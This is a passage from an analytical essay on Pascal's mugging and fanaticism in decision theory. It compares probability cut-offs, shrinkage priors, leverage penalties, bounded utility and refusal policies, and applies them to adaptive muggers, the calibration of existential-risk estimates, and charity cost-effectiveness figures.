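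| Total happy lives | With the safe option | With the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Taking the risk moves one percentage point of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 11, so it stochastically dominates playing safe. But events on the planet are the same whichever option someone chooses here, so it seems they shouldn't affect the choice. This principle is called separability. Together with stochastic dominance, it implies that the risky option is better even if the planet doesn't exist. The argument works for any probability *p*, as long as the risky option's payoff is slightly more than 1/*p* lives. Even for a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, it supports taking the risk at almost the same payoff as expected utility does.

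Russell replied that stochastic dominance and separability contradict each other when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose two planets each play a St. Petersburg game for happy lives, and the same coin settles both games, so that together they receive 2 × 2ⁿ lives. In a worse version, every prize is one life smaller. If both planets play the worse version, a second coin can decide which planet gets a single life and which gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each planet still has the right odds for the worse game, but the total is again 2 × 2ⁿ. Separability implies that the two better games are better than the two worse ones, while stochastic dominance implies that they are equally good.

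Wilkinson's argument needs separability only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell asks what could justify the principle for those gambles but not for others, since the distant planet seems equally irrelevant in both cases. That is a good challenge, but infinite gambles cause trouble for so many principles that separability's failure there may not be strong evidence against it in finite cases.

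Wilkinson's second argument considers uncertain events elsewhere that are independent of the choice. If they are uncertain enough, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, even when its chance of success is tiny. The risky option must then be better given at least one way those events might turn out, and since how they turn out shouldn't affect the choice, it must be better regardless. Russell answered that if fanaticism is true, stochastic dominance conflicts with the step from "better overall" to "better given at least one way those events might turn out", so the argument's conclusion is inconsistent with its premises. For example, a St. Petersburg game with one extra life in every prize stochastically dominates the ordinary game, but every result it could produce is finite, and a fanatic would therefore consider each one worse than a fresh ordinary game. Russell's replies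 weaken the case for fanaticism, but they don't show that a cut-off is right.

Christian Tarsney, whose proposal Kosonen also describes, uses stochastic dominance as the only test. A person may turn down an offer with a higher expected utility unless it dominates the alternatives after she includes her uncertainty about everything else of value. For any target total, keeping the wallet makes the difference if everything else falls short by less than one unit. The mugger's reward, if it is large enough, makes the difference if he is honest and everything else falls short by any amount. Paying dominates if, for every target, the reward is at least as likely to make the difference as the wallet is.

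Suppose the value of everything else follows a two-sided exponential distribution, which falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every *σ* units from its centre. Of the outcomes that miss a low target, about one in *σ* misses it by less than one unit. Pascal therefore has to pay only if the probability that the mugger is honest is at least about 1/*σ*, however much the mugger promises. If only his own future matters to him, and *σ* is 10,000 happy days, he may ignore a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. But eight billion people who each have forty years left have about 10¹⁴ days between them, and uncertainty about later generations could push *σ* above 10¹⁶. Someone who cared equally about everyone's days might then have to pay Bostrom's mugger.

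### Where to set the threshold

The French naturalist Buffon set his threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that sensible people ignored. Condorcet, a philosopher and mathematician, chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought worried nobody. Monton treats the threshold as partly subjective and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing fifty tails in a row.

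Kosonen cites two estimates of the chance that an impact will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord puts it at 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, while a narrower estimate, for human extinction from an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across, is 1 in 15 billion. The simplest cut-off gives these results:

| Threshold | Value of a St. Petersburg ticket | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 1 in 15 billion | Bostrom's mugger, at 10⁻¹⁶ |
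|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | $13 | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Condorcet | $17 | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Monton | $50 | counted | counted | ignored |

The two older thresholds fit Bernoulli's judgement about the game, but anyone who used them would spend nothing on finding dangerous asteroids, or on repairing a dam with a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Monton's threshold allows such spending, but anyone who used it would also have to accept many strange gambles.

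A threshold can also lead a group to reject something that would almost certainly work. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a million defence stations each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping it. If they all fire, the chance of success is over 99%. But if every operator uses Condorcet's threshold and considers only her own station, nobody fires. If the operators instead consider their joint chance of success, whether one of them should fire depends on how many other stations exist, including any she can't influence. Kosonen notes that this gives up separability even when the stations' chances are independent.

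Finally, someone who uses a cut-off still has to estimate probabilities accurately. Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is below Monton's threshold by only a factor of five. If the evidence does support 10⁻¹⁶, and his errors have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, as in Russell's second model, his estimate will be above the threshold about 41% of the time. He will then hand over his wallet if the promised payoff is large enough. Correcting the estimate first does not necessarily make him safer. With the prior that Russell assumes, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁶ is corrected to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, some 300 times Monton's threshold.

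## How far real estimates of long shots go wrong

Russell assumed, for illustration, that Pascal's estimates are typically off by three orders of magnitude. Evidence about real estimates suggests that this figure isn't far-fetched. However, most of this evidence concerns risks much more likely than 10⁻¹⁶, and we can learn more from it about the size of people's errors than about their direction.

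### Rare deaths and the form of the question

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked Americans how many people in the country die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as strokes. Random error could produce much of this pattern, as in the studies that Erev reanalysed, because the comparison groups answers by the true frequency. Each participant was also given one true figure as a guide. Those told that electrocution kills 1,000 people a year generally gave lower estimates than those told that road accidents kill 50,000.

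A recent survey found a much larger effect of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the extinction risks again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by artificial intelligence it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

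The two median answers about extinction differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 870 or more. Both would be off by about 870 if the true probability lay exactly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, and one would be off by more if it lay anywhere else.

We can't tell which one from the experiment, because it changed the format and supplied examples at the same time. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that when his team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated or only meant "very unlikely". Percentages can also mislead in the other direction. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission,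 described herself as an optimist about AI but put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

Comparisons don't always push estimates down. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is about 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of more than 20 and her second by a factor of about 1.4. Karger said he didn't yet know whether such comparisons help on average.

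The Forecasting Research Institute had also not tried the new format on specialists by the time of that interview. Its 2022 tournament used percentages. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median extinction probability of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, who have good records on short-range questions. An employee of the institute expected the format to affect both groups less than the public, since most of the experts had already thought about the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would change the estimates enormously.

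### When the argument itself is wrong

A careful calculation can also go wrong. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. The full probability is

(chance the argument is sound) × (calculated probability) + (chance it is flawed) × (probability of disaster if it is flawed)

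Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the possibility of a flaw adds a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe. This makes the total risk about a hundred times the calculated figure. Ord and his co-authors used the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

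With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, this correction can lower the calculated probability by at most a thousandth of its value, but it can raise it by any factor. It therefore gives little reason to discount long shots, and it can even help a mugger. Suppose Pascal applies the leverage penalty but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Hanson's counting argument is mistaken. If it is, he would give the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, the figure from the complexity prior, however many lives the mugger names. A promise of 10²⁰⁰ lives then has an expected value of at least 10⁷⁷ lives.

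### The deworming figures

Cost-effectiveness estimates can be far too optimistic even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone and the calculation involves no tiny probabilities. In 2011, GiveWell checked a widely used estimate for treating intestinal worms from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a standard reference work on global health. The published cost was $3.41 per disability-adjusted life year, which is equivalent to one lost year of healthy life. GiveWell found five errors in the underlying spreadsheet, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43. The original figure had made deworming look about 96 times better than it should have.

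Later in 2011, GiveWell still ranked a deworming charity second on its list of recommendations, but largely because of different evidence that treated children earn more as adults. Christian Smith, who worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for about two and a half years, writes in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that this evidence comes from a single study. The study has several odd features, which make it hard to predict the effect of today's programmes.

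GiveWell's multiplier of 0.13 for this evidence divides the measured benefit by about 8. GiveWell was still recommending deworming charities in 2019, so a heavy discount didn't rule them out. The treatment is so cheap that even an eighth of the measured gain in income would make it good value. In 2022, GiveWell removed these charities from its list of top charities because it now reserves the list for programmes it is highly confident in, but it said it might still fund them in other ways.

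In this case, the opportunity still looks promising after the correction. It's unknown whether it really is large, because the discounted figure still depends on the same study. The factors of 96 and 8 apply to different estimates, one of health and one of income, so multiplying them would be a mistake.

### A model of existential risk estimates

Estimates of existential risk have no comparable trials behind them. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, modelled what the optimizer's curse could do to them. In the simulation, a researcher ranks 100 threats by their estimated probability of wiping out humanity, with these inputs:

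- The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 10⁻⁷. The density is proportional to *x*^(−α), with α equal to 2, so threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
- Each estimate multiplies the true probability by a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Its standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, a figure titotal based on how widely experts disagree.

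In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was 60,000 times too high. In one run, a threat with an apparent probability of 6.64% had a true probability of 0.00002%. With only 10 threats, the overestimate fell to a factor of about 1,000. It grew roughly a hundredfold for each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors.

Unequal errors also distort the ranking. In one test, titotal gave half the threats errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the other half errors with a standard deviation of two. The top threat in the more uncertain half typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the less uncertain half, but it was actually about a quarter as dangerous.

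titotal stresses that nobody can check the model against real extinctions and that the power law is its weakest part. Earthquakes and wars of different sizes roughly follow power laws, but this doesn't show that the dangers of entirely different threats do. The model also leaves out errors that the estimates share, which would probably weaken the curse. With extreme enough inputs, the overestimate disappears or reaches a factor of a trillion. Even if the conclusion is right, titotal adds, a threat that is unlikely to kill everyone may still be worth preventing.

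In the comments, dan.pandori objected that the inputs fully explain the result. In a typical run, the true probabilities span about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight, so the ranking is mostly noise. In reply, titotal widened the range of true probabilities by lowering α to 1.5 and reduced the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overestimate was still a factor of more than 100.

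The objection carries more weight than this reply suggests, because these are median overestimates. Expected utility depends on the *average* true probability, which a few very dangerous threats can dominate. Bayes' rule gives both figures for any threat that the researcher puts at 1%, if no true probability can exceed 100%:

| α | Standard deviation of errors, in orders of magnitude | Median true probability | Average true probability | Correction to the 1% estimate |
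|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 3.6 million | divide by 36,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 85,000 | divide by 850 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 600 | divide by 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 270 | divide by 2.7 |

Someone deciding how much to spend on the threat should therefore divide the estimate by about 850 if they use titotal's main inputs, but by less than 3 if they use the inputs from the reply to dan.pandori. Natural phenomena usually have an α between 2 and 3, according to titotal, but no data show which value applies to threats to humanity.

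Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model excludes evidence. It makes highly probable threats very rare from the start, and the researcher in the model never revises an estimate after learning more about a particular threat. Jack_S argued that many people had independently come to see AI as dangerous before anyone ranked the risks, and that later developments supported them. titotal suspects instead that early overestimates spread through a close-knit community. The model can't settle this disagreement, because it treats the researcher's information as a single noisy number, with no record of its source.

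### Where people can learn the prior

Companies that test changes to their websites have the record that titotal lacks. They show each new version to a random group of users, compare the results with a control group, and launch the changes that did best. Because of this selection, the measured benefits of the launched changes tend to be too high. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) corrected such estimates at Meta with a prior learned from earlier experiments.

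The prior can come from data instead of intuition. The variance of past estimates is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the errors, and each experiment's sample gives a good measure of its error. If past estimates have a variance of 5 and their errors a variance of 4, the true effects have a variance of 1.

Meta had also repeated 167 experiments on new samples, so Mudd and colleagues could check the corrections against later results. The original estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.28 thousandths on average. Ordinary shrinkage, which uses the same prior for every experiment, reduced this to 1.12, and a hybrid method reduced it to 1.01, 21% below the uncorrected figure. The repeat results also contain errors, so these figures don't exactly measure how far the estimates were from the truth.

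Ordinary shrinkage did worse than the hybrid because it reduced the estimates for real winners too much. The hybrid gives each experiment its own prior variance, equal to a quarter of the sum of the squared estimate and the usual prior variance. If the usual prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, ordinary shrinkage reduces an estimate of 10 to 5, but the hybrid reduces it only to 9.6. The smaller reduction makes sense at Meta because an estimate ten standard errors from zero in a large randomized experiment is unlikely to be a fluke.

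The same rule works well when measurements are reliable, but it would fail completely on a claim as unreliable as the mugger's. If Pascal used it and let the error grow with the claim, as Karnofsky did, he would still count about a fifth of any large promise, so the mugger could offset the correction by promising five times as much.

### Whether the correction gives false precision

Smith doubts that the Bayesian correction can be made to work when no such record exists. He calls it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. Such solutions usually begin by assuming that people have something they don't, in this case a prior for the value of unfamiliar projects and a measure of how unreliable the estimates are.

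To show how little some probabilities mean, Smith imagines estimating the chance that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime. He thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A formula would use this number in the same way as the probability that a coin lands heads. Assigning equal probability to every possibility doesn't help either, since "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

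Karnofsky answers that intuition draws on many kinds of past experience, so his gut feeling may be a better prior than any he could write down. Smith replies that if Karnofsky had a definite prior in mind, he could draw it and calculate with it, however poorly justified it was. Since Karnofsky says he can rarely make the adjustment by formula, Smith considers his method ordinary critical thinking and objects to calling it Bayesian.

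Jim Buhler raised a related question about titotal's argument. A donor who has compared many health programmes knows roughly how good they are, so she has reason to distrust an extraordinary estimate for a new one. But that experience may be no help in judging a project to prevent extinction, and without a prior that covers both, she can't say how much to shrink the estimate for that project.

One reply to Smith is that people have to act anyway. Smith quotes Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that people must turn all uncertainty into probabilities before they can use it to decide. Smith denies that he needs probabilities to decide. Pascal can keep his wallet without naming a number, but if he wants to explain why he funds one long shot and not another, he needs some way to weigh them, and Smith offers no formula to replace the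 one he rejects.

A better reply is that using the uncorrected estimate also amounts to assuming something, either an extremely flat prior or almost no error, and Smith's own examples make both implausible. titotal similarly argues that anyone who distrusts the simulation for its lack of data should distrust the original risk estimates for the same reason.

Using a range of corrections also avoids false precision. Suppose Arnauld's benefactors know only that they should divide by something between 6 and 36,000. If their speculative project looks a hundred times better than nets, the corrected estimate runs from about 17 times better to 360 times worse, so the calculation doesn't show which is better. If the project looks a million times better, it stays ahead across the whole range. But they still have to defend the limits of the range, and a mugger can overcome any finite limit by raising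 his promise.

### Independent lines of evidence

Smith and Karnofsky largely agree about what to do. Karnofsky wants donors to check a promising story in several independent ways, and Smith recommends looking at it through several different models and asking experts who think differently. An opportunity that looks good from many angles is less likely to owe its appeal to one mistake. Choosing projects with observable results also helps, because those results show where a model fails.

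The benefit depends on how far the errors are independent. If *K* estimates each have an error variance of *r*², and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

*r*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*)

Suppose a hundred people estimate the log odds of a long shot, and their errors each have a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error is only 0.3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2.1, no better than averaging two independent estimates. Asking a million people instead of a hundred would hardly reduce it.

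The 2022 tournament gives reason to suspect such correlations are high. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general outlook influenced all three. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken existential risk seriously. When experts share a background, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, though they may also agree because they know the same facts.

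*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Karger sees more promise in testing people on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. These tests can show which ways of asking produce better estimates and how large a person's errors typically are, but not whether that person's errors are as small for events that have never happened.

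## The rules tested on an adaptive mugger and a genuine long shot

Nobody can check an estimate near 10⁻¹⁶ against a record of events, so the rules have to be judged by the decisions they lead to. Four offers make a reasonable test. Each costs 1 unit, the value of Pascal's wallet:

- The basic offer is Bostrom's, 10¹⁸ happy days at an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁶. It seems to be worth 100.
- The raised offer multiplies the promise by a million, to 10²⁴ days, and leaves the estimate at 10⁻¹⁶. It seems to be worth 10⁸.
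- The long shot is a one-in-a-million chance, calculated from long records, of a benefit worth a billion units. It seems to be worth 1,000.
- The demonstration is the basic offer again, but the mugger first shows evidence that is 10²⁰ times more probable if he is honest. Odds of 10¹⁶ to 1 against him become 10,000 to 1 in his favour.

A good rule should refuse the basic and raised offers and accept the long shot and the demonstration. The results depend on these parameters:

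- The flat discount multiplies every apparent value by 0.0001.
- Shrinkage uses an error as large as the claim for a bare promise, 10% of the claim for the long shot and 10.4% for the demonstration. With a normal error, 10.4% makes the claim 10²⁰ times more probable if it is right than if it is empty. The normal prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The power-law prior starts at 0.1, and its tail falls as *x*^(−1.5), which gives a mean of 0.3.
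- Russell's plan uses his stated prior (log odds centred on −16 with a standard deviation of 2) and the formula that follows from it. Errors have a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude for muggers and 0.1 for the long shot.
- The leverage penalty gives a benefit of *N* units a prior probability of 1/*N*. A mugger's request makes his story 100 times less probable, and the records behind the long shot favour it by 1,000 to 1.
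- The cut-offs are Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 and Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion.
- The limit on utility is 10¹⁰ units.
- The refusal policy comes from Mowshowitz's *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*. Pascal refuses any promise that rests on someone's word and pays once the evidence would cost a swindler more than he could gain.

| Rule | Basic offer | Raised offer | Long shot | Demonstration | How it tends to fail |
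|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100, pay | 10⁸, pay | 1,000, pay | 10¹⁸, pay | pays when it should refuse |
| Flat discount | 0.01, refuse | 10⁴, pay | 0.1, refuse | 10¹⁴, pay | both ways |
| Shrinkage, normal prior | 0.01, refuse | 10⁻⁸, refuse | 0.1, refuse | 10⁻¹⁶, refuse | refuses when it should pay |
| Shrinkage, power-law prior | 0.3, refuse | 0.3, refuse | 970, pay | 10⁹, pay | refuses good but rough estimates |
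| Russell's plan | 150,000, pay | 1.5 × 10¹¹, pay | 970, pay | 2 × 10¹¹, pay | pays when it should refuse |
| Leverage penalty | 0.01, refuse | 0.01, refuse | 1,000, pay | 5 × 10¹⁷, pay | pays for faked evidence |
| Condorcet's cut-off | 0, refuse | 0, refuse | 0, refuse | 10¹⁸, pay | refuses when it should pay |
| Monton's cut-off | 0, refuse | 0, refuse | 1,000, pay | 10¹⁸, pay | pays just above the threshold |
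| Limit on utility | 10⁻⁶, refuse | 10⁻⁶, refuse | 1,000, pay | 10¹⁰, pay | refuses benefits beyond the limit |
| Refusal policy | refuse | refuse | pay | pay | refuses honest offers that lack proof |

Five rules pass all four tests, partly because the offers are so far apart. Any cut-off between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁶ would pass, and so would any limit on utility between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ units. Shrinkage with a power-law prior passes more narrowly. If the error in the long shot were 30% of the claim instead of 10%, its corrected value would be about 0.7, and Pascal would turn it down. Under the normal error model, a completely empty claim would then be a miss of only 3.3 standard deviations, which is much more probable than so large a benefit is under the prior. The error model is at fault here, because engineers can be wrong by 30% about a dam without any serious chance that the dam poses no danger.

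Russell's plan accepts the basic offer even with the figures in his manuscript, which make the offer worth about 260 units. The plan can also wrongly reject a genuine long shot. If a council assumed the same three orders of magnitude of error in the engineers' calculation as in the alley, it would value the long shot at 0.18 and refuse it.

Limiting utility has a drawback that the table doesn't show. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of an immortal agent that reaches its limit after a million years and then has no reason to do anything. A higher limit postpones this but lets muggers promise more utility.

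### When the mugger knows the rule

The table assumes that the mugger doesn't know how Pascal decides. If he knows, he will change whichever part of the offer Pascal's rule responds to. If Pascal makes no correction, applies a flat discount or follows Russell's plan, the mugger only has to promise more.

Under Russell's plan, the mugger may also gain by looking less honest. In the two-type model, an offer at an apparent profit of 50% fails if Pascal's estimate is High and succeeds if it is Low, so the mugger should try to look like a Low type. In the second model, a mugger whom Pascal rates at 10⁻¹² needs an apparent value of about 0.4 units to get the wallet, while one rated at 10⁻²⁰ needs only about a millionth of a unit. The less honest-looking mugger has to promise about 300 times as many days, but promising more is no harder for him. Looking less honest therefore matters only if something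 restricts the apparent return he can offer.

The disguise also undermines the plan, which raises very low estimates only because they are probably mistakes. If every mugger makes himself look equally untrustworthy, his appearance carries no information, and Pascal should go back to the probability he assigned at home. With Russell's prior, that is 4 × 10⁻¹², which is still high enough that Pascal would hand over his wallet for the basic offer.

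Under Monton's cut-off, a mugger has to make himself seem more honest, because a promise counts for nothing if its probability is below the threshold. Evidence favouring him by a little more than five to one would raise Pascal's estimate from 10⁻¹⁶ to just over 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is enough to pass the threshold, and the value of the basic offer would then jump to more than 500 units. Condorcet's cut-off would require evidence of about 70 billion to one. If utility is instead limited to 10¹⁰ units, he has to raise the probability above 10⁻¹⁰, however much he promises.

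Someone who knows the threshold can also offer a bet whose large loss is unlikely enough to be ignored. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a person who treats any probability of 1 in 20 or less as zero. A friend proposes rolling a twenty-sided die, paying him a penny for any number from 1 to 19 and taking everything he owns for a 20. He ignores the chance of a 20 and agrees to play. After 14 rolls, he is more likely than not to have lost everything.

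Under the leverage penalty, the mugger has to supply evidence. With the parameters in the table, he needs a likelihood ratio above 100, but Pascal has to judge that ratio correctly. Suppose the mugger names the card that Pascal has drawn from each of two packs. A guess would succeed once in 2,704 attempts, and if Pascal uses that figure, he will value the offer at 27 units and pay. But swindlers can learn card tricks. If one in ten swindlers who try this trick can do it, the evidence favours magic by only ten to one, and the offer is worth 0.1 units.

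### Splitting the offer into small ones

A mugger can also split one large promise into many small ones. Under shrinkage with a normal prior, a claim of 100 units is worth 0.01, but a claim of 1 unit is worth 0.5. The mugger could therefore make a hundred separate promises of 1 unit and charge a hundredth of the wallet for each. Each promise seems worth more than its price, so the victim accepts them all and hands over the equivalent of the whole wallet.

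*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* has a similar example in which a mugger replaces one request for $20 with 2,000 requests for a penny. It concludes that the probability should fall exactly in proportion to the reward, because a steeper penalty would make the decision depend on how the mugger divides the same total. However, an exchange in *Pascal's Muggle* shows that a proportional penalty has the same weakness. A listener gives a probability of 1/*N* to a promise to save *N* lives for $5, and declines because other causes do better than one expected life for $5. The listener then offers a penny for *N*/500 lives. Under the same rule, the probability of that smaller promise is 500/*N*, so the penny buys one expected life, as the $5 would have.

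Yudkowsky adds a complexity penalty to prevent this. A simpler defence is to apply the rule to the total that one person promises, because all his promises depend on whether he is honest. A hundred claims of 1 unit from one stranger then count as a claim of 100 with an error of 100, and Pascal refuses.

### A cut-off based on the chance of malfunction

An adaptive mugger would have less influence over a threshold that didn't depend on his offer. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that an AI agent should ignore any hypothesis less probable than a serious failure of its own reasoning or senses, and he suggests a figure such as 10⁻¹⁰ for that probability. Such a failure would always explain apparent evidence for the hypothesis better than the hypothesis itself would, so he concludes that no evidence can bring the hypothesis back above the threshold.

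That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the mugger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and a malfunction is as likely as an honest mugger to produce the display in the sky. If nothing else could produce it, the story has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ after the display. That is still a million times less probable than a malfunction, but it is 10,000 times the threshold, and a promise of 10¹⁸ days would be worth 10¹² units.

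More reliable agents would also be easier to mug. Razdan suggests that groups could use a lower threshold, because several members are unlikely to malfunction at once. If each of three independent members has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of malfunctioning, the chance that a majority malfunctions is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. A committee with that threshold would take Bostrom's mugger seriously, although any member alone would ignore him.

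### Priors that allow for an opponent

Shmi, a contributor to LessWrong, suggested treating a mugger's offer differently from a fact about the world. In *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, Shmi lists three properties a suitable prior should have. It should match the ordinary complexity prior when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. It should penalize an attack by a less intelligent opponent, and the penalty should grow with the difference in intelligence. But it should not be able to distinguish an attack by a vastly more intelligent opponent from an honest situation. A clever enough mugger would therefore always succeed without the victim noticing.

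Shmi doesn't give a formula. One commenter replied that the complexity prior already includes worlds with hostile agents, so an agent with unlimited computing power would need no special rule. Another proposed that the prior for a bet with an expected value of *X* should be at most proportional to 1/*X*. This works much like the leverage penalty and doesn't depend on who chose the number, so the engineers' figure would need separate evidence to overcome the low prior.

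Mowshowitz's reply to Yudkowsky comes closer to making this distinction. He would give a larger number more weight if he could check the mathematics behind it. Saving 20,000 birds should matter much more than saving 2,000 if the figure comes from a sound calculation, but not if a pamphlet designer picked it. He suggests that people evolved their insensitivity to large numbers as a defence against made-up numbers. A commenter objected that the effect appears with as few as two people, since appeals for a single child raise more money than appeals for two or eight, which seems to have more to do with sympathy than with fraud.

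### Refusing as a policy

Refusal can be valuable even when an offer looks good, because a person who pays may attract more muggers. Suppose an offer has a corrected value of *V*, the wallet costs *c*, and paying attracts *k* further muggers who take the same amount and deliver nothing. Paying gains

*V* − *c* − *k* × *c*

and refusing is better if *k* is greater than *V*/*c* − 1. For an offer worth 2 units, Pascal should refuse if paying would attract two more swindlers. For the basic offer at its apparent value of 100, it would take 100. For the raised offer it would take 100 million, or one every night for about 270,000 years. The argument therefore works when the corrected value is modest, but a large enough promise outweighs any realistic number of swindlers.

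It also requires muggers to return and to know that Pascal pays. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post said that he could publish an essay promising to pay such muggers and still never meet one, because no reader would find it worth the trouble for $5. If paying attracts nobody, *k* is zero and refusal has no extra value. Even if paying does attract muggers, Pascal could pay at first and refuse once the requests became too frequent or too large. The same commenter added that someone who valued lives without limit would pay every mugger and look desperately for more money.

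In reply to another objection, Mowshowitz argued that his choice is linked to the choices of similar people in other worlds, including those the mugger claims to control. They can't all save vast numbers of people, so he thought their average impact could reasonably be capped at one life. This cap is a form of Hanson's counting argument, and it is the main defense against very large promises.

The policy argument is much stronger for charities. In his post for GiveWell, Karnofsky objected that donors who give to whichever charity has the highest estimated value have no way to reward openness or penalize secrecy. Charities then have a reason to claim they run the most promising kind of programme and to withhold details that might show they achieve less. Because charities seek money repeatedly and can learn what donors reward, and because the sums at stake are limited, these incentives can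 outweigh a high estimate. Karnofsky also asks for more evidence when someone wants more from him, which makes exaggeration less profitable without excluding anyone who can support a large claim.

Refusal has no such benefit when nobody is adapting. An asteroid doesn't become more dangerous because a government paid to look for it. But the people who write proposals for asteroid surveys may adapt, so a foundation could reasonably be strict about their claims and still accept a small probability that independent astronomers calculated.

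### Published research and a pint of beer

Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* is a harder case because the mugger has evidence for part of his story. In a pub, he asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint and hands him published research suggesting that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. He then says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery is developing the only vaccine but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. Pascal puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and the probability that the pint makes the difference at one in a million, which gives 10⁻¹⁵ for both. The mugger multiplies this by the number of future people:

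10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The mugger divides by 100 and says that a tenth of a life, at 20,000 days per life, is still worth 200 days, though the correct figure is 2,000. The mugger also concedes too much by dividing by 100, because people would live until the later catastrophe. If that catastrophe were equally likely at any time in the next billion years, the pint would still save about 5 lives in expectation.

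The research supports the number of future people but doesn't cover the brewery. Pascal has only the mugger's word for the plague and the unpaid bill, and he made up both probabilities on the spot. Even if the pint saves only a tenth of a life in expectation, it costs £20 per life saved, compared with about $1,000 for the best foreign aid by Kaas's rough figure. But if the 10⁻¹⁵ is too high by a factor of 50, aid is the better choice, and errors ten or a hundred times larger than that are plausible.

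The rules disagree about the pint:

- Monton's cut-off counts the 10⁻¹⁵ chance of stopping the plague but ignores the 10⁻¹⁷ chance of securing the full billion years, so the answer depends on which outcome Pascal considers.
- The leverage penalty hardly helps. About eight billion people are alive, and Pascal has excellent evidence that he is one of them. Even if only one of them will decide the fate of 10¹⁶ others, each has over a million lives at stake on average, far more than the mugger claims for the pint.
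- A fixed scale factor can work as long as the research limits the promise to 10¹⁶ lives. But the mugger could switch to research about settling other galaxies, for which *Pascal's Muggle* uses a figure of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life.
- Shrinkage refuses if Pascal treats the error as being as large as the claim, which is reasonable for the story about the brewery.
- The refusal policy also refuses, because a man who buys drinks for anyone with a story about extinction will hear many such stories.

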